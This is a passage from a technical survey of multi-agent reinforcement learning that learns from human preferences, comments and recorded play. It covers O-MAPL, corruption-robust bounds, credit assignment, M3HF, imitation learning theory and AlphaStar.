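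They tested O-MAPL on battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with 2,000 labelled pairs per task. These are some of the win rates, in percent, with labels from a simple rule:

| Battle | Imitating the preferred recordings | Reward model first, then agents | Action values, unweighted sum | O-MAPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 38.1 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| Protoss, 20 against 20 | 39.8 | 38.7 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
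| Zerg, 20 against 20 | 19.9 | 5.7 | 22.5 | 24.8 |
| Corridor | 89.3 | 49.0 | 93.9 | 93.2 |

O-MAPL had the highest win rate in 16 of the 19 battles and tied for the highest in another. Most of its advantage over the two-stage method seems to come from skipping the reward model, since the unweighted version also skips it and was never more than 9 points behind. The two-stage method often did worse than simply imitating the recordings labelled as better.

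Bui and colleagues write that no preference data sets with human labels exist for multi-agent RL, so they made their own. They first labelled pairs of recorded games by a rule, which marked the recording from the stronger group of players as better even if that game had gone badly. They also had the language model GPT-4o choose between written descriptions of the two games, including each unit's health and position. O-MAPL did better with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule-based ones in 18 of the 19 battles. This is encouraging for anyone who can't afford human judges, but it doesn't show how well O-MAPL would work with labels that contain people's mistakes.

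The method also works only for cooperative teams. The opposing army in these battles follows the game's built-in program, and Bui and colleagues say settings that mix cooperation and competition would need different methods.

### When some of the labels are wrong

Random mistakes are fairly harmless because they average out over many comparisons, but deliberate ones don't. In a competitive game, someone may have a reason to make deliberate mistakes, such as a judge who wants one side to learn badly. Nika and colleagues, in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study how much damage such tampering can do. They assume an attacker can see the whole data set and change a fraction ε of it in any way, including both recordings and labels. As in the theory of Zhang and colleagues, each player has its own labels, the honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry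 formula, and the game is linear in known features.

Their algorithms fit the rewards with a method that trims suspicious data, estimate action values with similar protection against outliers, and then look for the policies with the smallest estimated gap. With n players and m comparisons, the main terms of the error bounds are:

| Coverage of the honest data | Type of equilibrium | Bound on the gap | Fast enough to run? |
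| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | Nash | n × (ε^(1−o(1)) + 1/√m) | No |
| Unilateral | Nash | n × (√ε + 1/√m) | No |
| Unilateral | Coarse correlated | n × (√ε + 1/√m) | In principle |

A term in ε with exponent 1 − o(1) is almost proportional to ε. The second and third bounds also have terms that shrink as the algorithm runs longer. More data reduces the 1/√m term but not the part that depends on ε, so it cannot remove the attacker's influence.

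If an attacker controls 1% of the data, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1. Halving the part of the bound due to corruption requires halving the corrupted share under uniform coverage but cutting it to a quarter under unilateral coverage, so thinner data are more vulnerable. It is an open question whether a better algorithm could avoid the square root.

These short forms leave out factors that can be very large. In the full theorem for uniform coverage, the corruption term contains a factor of at least e^H, where H is the number of steps in the game. For 10 steps, e^H is about 22,000, so the bound is informative only if the corrupted share is tiny or the game is very short. The bound for unilateral coverage grows much more slowly, as H^2.5.

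The first two algorithms are too slow because they have to examine every possible set of policies, and even with known rewards, finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general-sum games. The third instead computes a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker goal in which the players may coordinate their random choices and none of them gains by deciding in advance to ignore the shared plan. For example, the two hunters could toss one coin and both hunt stag on heads and hare on tails. Each then gets 3.5 on average, more than either would get by ignoring the coin and always hunting hare (3) or always hunting stag (2). In a one-step zero-sum game between two players, the weaker goal is enough to find a Nash equilibrium, because each player's own mix of actions under such a plan is an equilibrium strategy.

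Nika and colleagues ran no experiments and left testing the algorithms to future work. Even the third algorithm may be slow when the corrupted share ε is small and the number of features d that describe the game is large, because its running time includes the term (nd)^log(1/ε).

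## Deciding which agent in a team the feedback is about

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, define credit assignment as the problem of attributing credit or blame to individual agents for a team's success or failure. Suppose three chefs in a game fail to deliver a salad because one of them stood in the doorway. If a person marks the game as bad and the program penalises every chef, the one who chopped the lettuce correctly learns to stop chopping.

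Contests between teams have the same problem. The result of a football match shows which side did better, but not which defender was out of position. A team can also lose without anyone on it making a mistake, because the other team played well.

The proposed solutions ask different things of the person. The counts in this table are for two recorded games by a team of five:

| What the person does | Answers needed | What the method assumes |
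| --- | --- | --- |
| Says which game the team played better | 1 | Enough comparisons will reveal who contributed |
| Ranks the agents within each game | 2 rankings | The agents' jobs are similar enough to compare |
| Marks each agent in each game as good or poor | 10 | The person can tell whose fault something was |
| Says, for each agent, in which game it did better | 5 | Whoever judges an agent knows what is good for the team |
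| Comments in ordinary language | 1 or 2 comments | A program can turn the comment into a sensible reward |

### One verdict for the whole team

Judging whole games takes the person the least work, but the program then has to divide the credit among the agents. Bui and colleagues do this by treating the team's value as a weighted sum of the agents' individual values. *Decoding Global Preferences* (2024) instead uses a cascade of Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to capture how a judgement depends on timing and cooperation. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates one advantage for the team and a separate one for each agent.

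No such method can divide the credit correctly if the agents' behaviour never varies separately. Suppose that in every recording two chefs both work or both stand idle, and people prefer the recordings in which the chefs work. A reward of 1 for each chef's work fits these preferences, but so does a reward of 2 for the first chef and 0 for the second, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the total. The program can tell the two apart only if it has a recording in which one chef works and the other doesn't. The one-player deviations that Zhang and colleagues require for finding an equilibrium would help here too.

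### Ranking and labelling the members

In *DPM*, Kang, Lee and Yun (2024) compare individual agents' contributions as well as whole games. They use language models to collect the preferences and report large improvements over other methods in StarCraft battles.

Mu and colleagues object that comparing agents makes sense only if they have similar roles. It is hard to say, for example, whether a goalkeeper contributed more than a striker. A ranking is also relative, so one agent comes last even when all of them play well.

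Some of the mistakes language models make when ranking do little harm. Lin (2025) shows that, with a suitable method, inconsistent rankings lead to uninformative rewards. If a model prefers A to B half the time and B to A the other half, the best-fitting reward is the same for both, so the agents get no signal instead of a wrong one. This doesn't help with consistent mistakes, such as always favouring the agent that moves the most.

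A person can also point out which agents did badly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, using a simulation in which five unmanned boats defend an island against five faster evaders. After each game, every defending boat gets a label of good or poor, and the program treats each good boat as preferred to each poor one. A game with three good boats and two poor ones therefore gives 3 × 2 = 6 comparisons, while a game where all five get the same label gives none.

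Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on labels from 10,000 games and added its predictions, multiplied by a weight, to the task's own reward. They then continued training pursuers that already defended the island successfully in 85.3% of games. They tested three rules separately, with these results in percent:

| Rule for the pursuers | Reward model's accuracy with team verdicts | Its accuracy with a label for each boat | Rule followed before | Rule followed after | Successful defence after |
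| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay inside a circle | 99.9 | 99.9 | 67.7 | 72.4 | 84.7 |
| Don't cross another pursuer's path dangerously | 80.6 | 99.3 | 38.6 | 45.0 | 89.5 |
| Take one evader each | 84.0 | 94.7 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 88.7 |

Individual labels made no difference for the circle but helped a lot with the other two rules, which depend on how the boats move relative to each other. Behaviour changed less, by 5 to 8 percentage points. The defence held up when the weight was 5 or less but failed in every game when the weight was 25 or more. Kim and colleagues didn't train any pursuers on team verdicts, so they showed the advantage of individual labels only for the reward model's predictions.

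Despite the study's title, a script written by ChatGPT, not a person, labelled the boats using the three rules. The same script later measured how well the boats followed those rules. When Kim and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy was still 91% or higher for every rule. But blaming a boat for a teammate's mistake is a different kind of error, which a person is more likely to repeat.

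The game is formally zero-sum, but only the pursuers learned. The evaders headed straight for the island without trying to dodge. Advising the pursuers to take one evader each may work against such opponents but not against evaders that have learned to lure a pursuer away.

### A separate judge for every agent

Mu and colleagues give each agent its own teacher, which avoids comparing agents with each other. Each teacher compares two recordings and picks the one in which its agent served the team better. Their method, MAGPIE, fits a reward model to each teacher's choices and trains the team on the sum of the predicted rewards.

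Mu and colleagues start their argument from an idealised procedure. One agent tries a different policy while its teammates keep theirs, and it keeps the new policy if its teacher prefers the result. This is repeated for every agent until no teacher prefers any change. They assume that a teacher prefers a change exactly when it raises the team's expected return. Every accepted change then raises the return, so the procedure can never go back to an earlier set of policies. Because the number of policies is finite, the procedure must stop. At that point no agent can raise the team's return by changing its policy alone, so the result is a Nash equilibrium of the team's game.

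The result may still be poor. If the two hunters from the stag hunt are a team and pool their catch, they get 8 when both hunt stag, 6 when both hunt hare, and 3 when they split up. When both start by hunting hare, neither teacher will approve a switch to stag, because one hunter switching alone lowers the total from 6 to 3. The procedure therefore stops at 6, although 8 was possible.

The practical method maximises the sum of the learned rewards instead. For this, Mu and colleagues also assume that when a change improves one agent's own reward, its teammates together lose less than that agent gains. They then prove that any policies that maximise the sum are a Nash equilibrium for the team's true reward. If each of n reward models is off by at most e per step, an agent might still gain up to

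2ne / (1 − γ)

by changing alone. With three agents and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 600e, so even small errors in the learned rewards can matter.

This approach depends mainly on the assumption that teachers know what is good for the team. A chef who fetches onions faster may also get in a teammate's way, so the chef's teacher has to solve the credit problem by working out whether the team gains overall.

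Mu and colleagues also assume that teachers are consistent, so that their preference between two stretches of play doesn't depend on when in the game they happen. In football, passing the ball around without attacking is sensible for a team that is ahead near the end, but pointless at the start. Including the clock and the score in the state would solve this. Shifting standards are harder to fix, as with the people who rated the virtual dog's detour differently depending on how the dog had behaved before.

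The next assumption is that preferences are transitive, so a teacher who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. This is reasonable for a team with a fixed task. But in a competitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, a teacher who prefers whichever policy wins will prefer paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors.

Adding up the rewards also requires a common scale. Even a teacher who never makes mistakes only reveals which recording is better, not by how much. Suppose a change raises one agent's reward by 1 and lowers another's by 2, so the team should reject it. If the first agent's reward model ranks recordings correctly but triples every reward, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the team accepts the change. The proof of the error bound assumes the same scale for every agent, although each reward model learns from a different teacher.

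The most important restriction is that all the agents must share one true reward. Suppose each player in rock-paper-scissors has a teacher who wants that player to win. The teachers will keep approving switches forever, in the same cycle as naive self-play. No shared reward rises with each switch, because every switch helps one player exactly as much as it hurts the other. Summing the players' rewards doesn't help, because the sum is always 0. Every pair of policies therefore maximises it, including paper against rock, which has a Nash gap of 2.

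The theorem therefore does not cover opponents that learn, but it can cover a team whose opponents have fixed policies, because those opponents are then part of the environment.

All of MAGPIE's teachers were scripts. In three navigation and communication tasks, including Spread and Reference, they scored each agent on measures suited to its role, such as distance from the landmarks and collisions. In a simulated phone factory, they scored the three stages of the production line on output, energy use and overflowing buffers. Over five random seeds, MAGPIE did about as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, though it was slightly slower and slightly worse in Spread.

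MAGPIE also did better than two methods that use whole-team judgements, but the comparison favoured MAGPIE. Mu and colleagues gave the other two methods a random label whenever the individual teachers disagreed, to imitate a person overwhelmed by too many agents. This assumes that people can't weigh up a mixed performance, which may or may not be true.

Each agent needs 300 comparisons per feedback session, and there are many sessions. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per pair. At that rate, each real teacher would spend 15 to 25 minutes on every session.

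### Comments in ordinary language

People who watch a team usually have more to say than "good" or "worse than before". *M3HF* lets them say it in their own words. Training goes in rounds, each with the following steps:

1. The agents train for a fixed period. In the cooking game Overcooked, this is 200 iterations of 25 games.
2. Training pauses, and a person watches recordings of the current agents and writes a comment, such as "I think the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion".
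3. A language model, GPT-4o, splits the comment into advice for particular agents and advice for everyone.
4. The language model chooses a reward template for each agent and fills in the details. Templates can reward being close to something, taking a certain action or bringing about a certain state. For the red chef, the new reward is minus the distance between the chef and the onion.
5. The program adds the new reward to that agent's existing ones and gives each a weight.

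The weights are meant to limit the damage from bad advice. A new reward starts with a weight of 1 divided by the number of rewards the agent now has. The program shrinks the older weights, with the oldest shrinking most, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the task's own reward has a weight of 1 and the decay factor is 0.8. After the first comment, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, or about 0.62 and 0.38 after rescaling. The program then raises the newest weight by a fixed amount if the team's score on the original task has gone up, and lowers it otherwise.

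The templates can have side effects. The red chef's reward is highest right next to the onion, so on its own it discourages the chef from ever leaving the onion on the chopping board. The task's own reward or a later comment has to correct this.

The main experiments used three chefs in three kitchen layouts, with two recipes. Each chef could see only a 5 × 5 area of the 7 × 7 kitchen. A correct salad earned 200 points, and people commented at most five times during training. The comparison methods were IPPO, in which each agent learns independently; MAPPO, in which the agents share a policy and a central value estimate; and an earlier method designed for this version of the game. M3HF outperformed all three in each of the six combinations of layout and recipe, with three random seeds per combination. With the simpler recipe, it reached the best possible performance in fewer than five rounds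 of comments.

In the divided kitchen with the harder recipe, further tests compared versions of the method:

| Version | Average return |
| --- | --- |
| A single comment, at the start of training | 43.1 |
| Comments turned directly into rewards, without sorting or templates | 45.3 |
| Sorting and templates, but no adjustment of weights by score | 68.7 |
| Full method | 102.7 |

Commenting on what the agents actually do seems to matter a good deal. For another test in the same kitchen, the researchers designed rewards for individual chefs in advance. After 400 iterations, agents with the best of these rewards scored 68.9, compared with 164.8 for M3HF. Several chefs would crowd around the same object, a problem a person can see in a recording but might not predict.

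To test poor feedback, the researchers gave the agents a false comment in every round, such as that they had made two salads and had nothing to improve. The team performed only slightly worse than IPPO, the algorithm that M3HF builds on. This suggests that useless comments do little damage, but harmful advice, such as to guard the plates from teammates, would have been a tougher test. In a separate test, comments from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, also brought little benefit because they were too vague, though newer models would probably do better.

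*M3HF* includes a proof that the gains from helpful comments accumulate, while bad ones lower the return by at most a fixed amount. The proof assumes that the agents learn a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward they have and that the program measures changes in the score accurately. The fixed amount can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows a bad reward with a quarter of the weight to lower the total return by half of its largest possible value.

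Adjusting the weights also brings back the credit problem. The chefs share one score, so if a comment helps the red chef and misleads the blue one, both new rewards gain weight when the score rises and lose weight when it falls.

A learning opponent would make this worse, because the score could fall after good advice if the opponent had improved faster than the team. Testing the team against the same saved opponents before and after each comment could avoid this. *M3HF* doesn't have this problem in its one competitive experiment, a five-a-side football game, because the opponent is the game's built-in program. People watched a minute of play and gave advice such as "agents should run into space", and the team won more often than teams trained with the comparison methods.

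People watched and commented in *M3HF*, but "human" advice can be much less direct. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward each agent for agreeing with what they call human expertise. They used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests, to extract rules from recorded play, then selected a few that agreed with human knowledge. Under one rule, a StarCraft unit should move if its health is below 15 or it can't attack. Each agent gets its own signal this way, without a person judging what it did.

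### Guiding one agent and predicting the rest

A person could guide just one agent and let the others adapt, rather than correcting every agent. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of cars merging onto a motorway, where telling one car to yield can be enough to coordinate the rest.

They predict the effect with a multi-agent influence diagram, which shows each agent's decisions, the information available for each decision, and the outcomes that affect the agent's reward. From this they derive a relevance graph, in which an arrow from one decision to another means that the best choice for the second depends on how the first is made. If the arrows form a loop, agents that learn separately may never settle on matching choices. If there is no loop, one can solve the decisions in order.

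The two hunters now each keep their own catch, and their choices depend on each other in a loop, since each should hunt stag only if the other is likely to. Suppose a person gives the first hunter a bonus of 4 for hunting stag. Stag is now worth 8 to that hunter if the other joins in and 4 if not, while hare is worth 3 either way. The first hunter will therefore hunt stag whatever the second does, and the second does best to join in, earning 4 instead of 3. Guiding one agent moves both to the better equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium if the bonus is later removed.

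A bonus of 2 is too small to remove the loop. The first hunter gets only 2 for hunting stag alone, so both hunting hare is still an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues' diagrams for targeted guidance have no loop, but a particular game may still have one, depending on how strongly the guidance binds the agent.

Their method gives the chosen agent an extra goal that doesn't conflict with the team's task. A small additional network takes in what the agent observes and how well it is meeting the extra goal, and its output feeds into the agent's learning. Training aims to maximise the causal effect of the guidance, which is how much the guidance raises the probability that the team achieves both goals. Liu and colleagues prove that a best intervention exists under mild mathematical conditions, but not that it always leads to the preferred equilibrium.

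They tested this in a navigation task and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. In Hanabi, the extra goal was to follow a convention that human players use, called "5 Save". The results, from five random seeds, support three conclusions:

- Agents that learned independently did about as well with one guided teammate as agents trained centrally, and sometimes better.
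- Guiding every agent gave similar results on the main task but often failed to achieve the extra goal.
- Rewarding the chosen agent for the extra goal without the additional network achieved that goal, but the team did worse on the main task.

No people took part in the experiments. The convention came from human players, but a program measured how well the agent followed it. The experimenters chose the guided agent in advance and leave open how to pick the right one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram has to be complete and accurate, which is hard to ensure in a realistic setting.

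The method is for teams with a shared reward. Guiding one hunter helps because the other hunter can predict what the guided hunter will do. The same predictability can be harmful against an opponent. In matching pennies, the player with a large bonus for heads lost because it was predictable.

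## Demonstrations and records of human play

Records of human play already contain conventions like Hanabi's "5 Save", which Liu and colleagues had to write down as a goal before an agent could follow it. They also contain openings, tactics and many mistakes. Such records can be plentiful. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a benchmark for learning from recorded StarCraft II games, draws on a collection of millions of human games that the game's publisher released.

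An agent can copy the recorded actions, infer the rewards the players were pursuing, or learn by itself with a penalty for straying from human play. Copying is often enough for an agent that acts alone, but in a competitive game, an agent that exactly reproduces an unbeatable player's recorded actions can still be easy to beat.

### Copying, inferring and staying close

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. For a single agent, it looks for the policy π that maximises

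Σ log π(a | s)

over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a. In a game, each player i gets its own copy, which maximises Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) over that player's recorded actions. If there are few enough states to list, the solution is simply to count. As Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, the copy takes each action as often as the person did in that state, and chooses at random in states that the records don't contain.

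Suppose someone plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and chooses rock 40 times, paper 35 times and scissors 25 times. A policy trained to copy this person plays in the same proportions, so an opponent who always plays paper wins 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 per round on average against either of them.

Inverse RL looks for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour, and then trains an agent on it. With one agent, the person's policy must earn at least as much under this reward as any other policy. In a game, there is one reward function for each player, and the demonstrators' policies πᴱ must form a Nash equilibrium:

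Vᵢ(πᴱ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, πᴱ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ

The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues compares behavioural cloning and inverse RL for single agents. Cloning takes little computation, but its errors can compound. A cloned driver that drifts towards the verge encounters views missing from the recordings, steers worse and drifts further. DAgger, an interactive method, deals with this by having the demonstrator show what to do in the states the agent reaches. Inverse RL avoids the problem because the agent practises in the environment, but most versions have to solve a complete RL problem every time they revise the reward. A third method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), doesn't infer a reward function. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the person's, and trains the agent to fool the classifier. A successful agent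 visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the person does.

An agent can also learn from the game's own reward and use human play as an anchor. If τ is a policy cloned from people, the agent maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a) log [π(a)/τ(a)] over all actions, which is 0 when the policies are identical and grows as they diverge. For a single decision with known action values Q(a), the best policy is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). A large λ therefore gives a policy close to the clone, and a small λ gives one that depends little on human play. In a game, each player has its own penalty, and Q(a) also depends on how the others play.

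### Why an exact copy can still lose

Suppose Black can either play quietly, which leads to a draw, or set a trap. White has three possible replies to the trap, one of which wins while the other two lose. Strong players all know the winning reply, so nobody sets the trap and it never appears in records of their games. A copy of White trained on those records plays perfectly in every recorded position but has to guess in this one, so Black wins two times in three. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, setting the trap earns Black an average of ⅓ against the copy, but −1 against the original player.

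Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, describe this difference with two measures. They imagine a navigation app that learns to recommend routes by imitating an earlier version. The value gap is the most that any driver loses under the new app if everyone follows its advice:

value gap = maxᵢ [Jᵢ(demonstrator) − Jᵢ(copy)]

Here Jᵢ is driver i's expected total reward. An app's regret is the most any one driver could gain by ignoring its advice while the others follow it. The regret gap is the copy's regret minus the demonstrator's. In the trap example, the value gap is 0, because the copy draws as the original did, but the regret gap is ⅓.

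Tang and colleagues split a player's gain from deviating into three parts. For Black and the trap, these are:

| Part of the gain | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| How much better the deviation does against the copy than against the demonstrator | ⅓ − (−1) = 4/3 |
| What the deviation would have gained against the demonstrator | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| How much worse off the player was under the copy before anyone deviated | 0 |
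| Total | ⅓ |

Ordinary imitation controls only the third part. The first part depends on what the demonstrator would have done in positions that never came up, which can't be learned from records of the demonstrator's games. Tang and colleagues prove that a copy can match the demonstrator's states and actions exactly, which is the goal of GAIL, and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

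*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that exactly matching equilibrium demonstrations is enough to reproduce an equilibrium if the demonstrators visit every state. The match must include actions as well as states. Rock-paper-scissors has only one state, so a player who always chooses rock visits the same states as an equilibrium player. Methods that learn from positions alone may therefore fail to reproduce an equilibrium.

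Covering only the deviations that would make sense against the original player is not enough. The records in the trap example already do this, because setting the trap against the original is a blunder. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) show that it is not enough, using a game with the same structure. The game has three states, and one player decides at the start whether to go to a harmless state or to one where equilibrium play favours the opponent. Equilibrium players never enter the second, so a copy learns nothing about it. For any method that only reads records, there is a game of this kind in which the expected Nash gap is at least (H − 1)/60, where H is the number of steps, however many records the method has.

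### When records are enough to learn an equilibrium

If the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, *Learning Equilibria from Data* gives a bound for cloning that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

Nash gap ≤ C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(S × A × log²(2S/δ) / N)

Here S is the number of states, A is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, and N is the number of recorded games. The coefficient C measures how poorly the records cover the states that an exploiting opponent would reach. Each state has a ratio of how often the opponent best suited to beat the copy would go there to how often the demonstrators did, and C is the sum of the two players' largest ratios. If the trap appears in one recorded game in 1,000 and the exploiting opponent always sets it, the ratio for that state is 1,000. If the trap never appears in the records, C is infinite and the bound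 gives no guarantee.

Cloning needs a number of games proportional to C²/ε² to reach a Nash gap of ε, if C is the worst value it could take for any copy. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* proves that no method that only reads records can do better than C/ε² in every game. A ratio of 1,000 therefore multiplies the games required by at least 1,000, and by up to a million with cloning. The dependence on ε is the same, so a cleverer way of reading the records can't help much with precision. (Unilateral coverage, the condition from work on preference data, deals with the same missing positions.)

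There are some ways around this. One is to restrict the kind of game. Bergerault and colleagues prove that cloning is safe without any condition on coverage if each demonstrator's policy is the best one whatever the others do, like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. With n players and an average cloning error of ε, no player can then gain more than

2nε / (1 − γ)²

by deviating. For two players, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 4, compared with a largest possible gain of 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the bound is 400 and the largest possible gain is only 200, so the guarantee is empty. Few competitive games have such dominant strategies anyway. Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to games in which best replies change only a little when the opponent's policy does, but someone first has to work out how much they change.

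Another way is to generalise from recorded positions to similar ones. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compare the features of states rather than individual states, which can be far less demanding. They tested this on a 72-state game in which two agents race to the corner of a 3 × 3 grid. Cloning failed both with a table of states and with hand-made features based on the agents' relative positions. With a linear neural network, the Nash gap fell to zero. The right representation can therefore make up for gaps in the records, but they acknowledge that finding one is difficult.

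The most reliable remedy is to ask the demonstrator about the missing positions. Tang and colleagues do this for every possible deviation, but the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. *Learning Equilibria from Data* gives a faster algorithm, whose number of questions grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the target gap. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* reduces this to 1/ε², so halving the gap takes 4 times as many questions instead of 256. In the newer algorithm, one player explores as widely as possible while the demonstrator plays the other side. The algorithm records and clones the demonstrator's replies, then swaps the roles.

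Viano and colleagues built a version of this with neural networks and tried it on Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win. The demonstrator was a program that plays perfectly. These are the percentages of games that the trained first players won:

| Opponent | Cloning | Cloning with questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to beat the policy | 0 | 21 |
| Perfect player with noise, level 1 | 0 | 32 |
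| Level 2 | 5 | 60 |
| Level 3 | 21 | 81 |
| Level 4 | 40 | 92 |
| Level 5 | 54 | 97 |

The clone learned from a player that never loses, yet it won no games against its challenger and only about half against the noisiest opponent. An agent that could ask the player questions did much better, but it still failed to win 79% of games against its own challenger. Unlike a program, a person would tire of answering questions about strange positions, and might not know the right reply to a move that no sensible opponent makes.

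Nearly all of this theory assumes that the recorded players follow an equilibrium, which people don't do. This makes human records worse to copy, but games between players of mixed ability may include some of the positions missing from equilibrium play, such as those where one player sets a bad trap and the other punishes it.

### Guessing the rewards behind the moves

An agent that knows the rewards can work out the right reply even in positions missing from the data. Inverse RL tries to infer the rewards from play, but equilibrium play reveals little about them.

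Even with one agent, demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous, because a reward of 0 for everything explains any behaviour. Games add to this ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two hunters who both hunt stag. Their behaviour shows that neither would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts stag, but not what a hunter gets for hunting stag alone or what both get for hunting hare. The inferred rewards may therefore have equilibria that the real game lacks, or lack some that it has.

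Rewards are even harder to infer from records of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the records show both players choosing each move a third of the time but don't show who won. The usual rules fit these records, but so do reversed rules, under which every win is a loss and every loss a win. An agent that inferred the reversed rules would believe that rock beats paper. The records would also look the same whether the players were playing for a million points a round or for nothing.

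Researchers often get around this by assuming that players make mistakes of a particular kind. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better moves more often but not always, with probabilities that follow

log [P(a)/P(b)] = η × (expected payoff of a − expected payoff of b)

The number η measures how precisely players choose. If η is 1, a move that someone plays 2.7 times as often as another is worth 1 point more. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, use this link between frequencies and the size of payoffs to recover payoffs in zero-sum games. If the players have m and n moves, the formula gives m + n − 2 equations. In rock-paper-scissors, that is 4 equations for 9 unknown payoffs, which is too few, so they also assume that the payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that the records determine the weights if and only if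 d of the equations for the weights are independent.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors fails this test even if the only unknown is the stake. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, every move is worth 0 whatever the stake, so the stake doesn't affect how often players choose each move. If only the prize for beating scissors with rock were unknown, the method could recover it, but η would still have to be known, because doubling all the payoffs and halving η gives the same play.

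The quantal response model assumes that players err at random, and less often when an error would reduce their payoff more. GAIL similarly includes a term that favours random behaviour, to allow for noisy and imperfect demonstrations. The quantal response assumption matters most with human demonstrators, because people also have habits and share misconceptions. The person who played rock 40 times and scissors 25 times may simply like rock. With η at 1, the formula would still give rock a value log(40/25), or about 0.47 points, higher than scissors.

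### AlphaStar and the value of staying close

The best-known use of human records in a competitive game is AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build an army and control up to hundreds of units in real time, while seeing only what their own units can see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible choices at each step at about 10²⁶, and a game has thousands of steps.

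AlphaStar's developers first trained a network to imitate human games of StarCraft II. The network also received a summary of the strategy the human player had followed. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) reports that this summary listed the first 20 buildings and units. The developers then refined the network on games by players rated above 6,200. Before any reinforcement learning, it ranked above 84% of human players on the game's official server.

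AlphaStar then learned by RL against a league of current and past agents, some of which trained to find weaknesses in the others. Throughout this training, agents received a penalty when their action probabilities differed from those of the clone trained on human games, and some received a reward for following a strategy summary taken from a human game. After 44 days, the final agents had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three races, above 99.8% of ranked players.

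Vinyals and colleagues also measured what each use of human data contributed, in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and 10¹⁰ steps of training. The ratings are on the Elo scale, with a program that does nothing at 0:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Cloning without any RL | 936 |
| RL that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the clone's policy | 1,400 |
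| The same, with strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was far weaker than the game's own "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning that started from the clone added only 84 points on its own, but 380 with a penalty that kept the agent near human play. A lead of 84 points corresponds to an expected score of about 62% against the weaker player, and a lead of 380 to about 90%.

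Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, since it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random exploration almost never produces the thousands of correct steps needed to benefit from aircraft. Without the penalty, an agent can forget a human strategy before learning to use it well. The experiment doesn't prove that learning from scratch is impossible in StarCraft, because a longer run might have produced a stronger agent.

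AlphaStar's ratings are also weak evidence of how exploitable it is. It played anonymously, so opponents couldn't study it and prepare for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how it would perform under repeated play.

Later StarCraft systems put more effort into choosing and using the records. *TStarBot-X* (2020) found that directly cloning its processed human games worked poorly, so it reweighted the examples. *AlphaStar Unplugged* applied RL to a fixed set of human games, without further play during training, and its agents won 90% of games against the earlier AlphaStar clone. This suggests that agents learn more from records when they also use the games' outcomes. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), where language models play StarCraft, the training games came from strong models instead of people, and selecting games with a scoring function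 worked better than training on every win.

### Diplomacy and conventions

Human records have a different use when an agent needs other players to cooperate, because they can show which convention those players follow. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria, and self-play may settle on either. An agent that has learned to keep right gets 1 with copies of itself but 0 with people who keep left.

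A strong enough penalty for departing from human play can keep agents on the human convention. If people keep left 90% of the time and two agents train together with a penalty weight of λ = 1, the only stable outcome is for both to keep left about 96% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to rule out the other convention, and agents that start by keeping right continue to do so more than 99.9% of the time.

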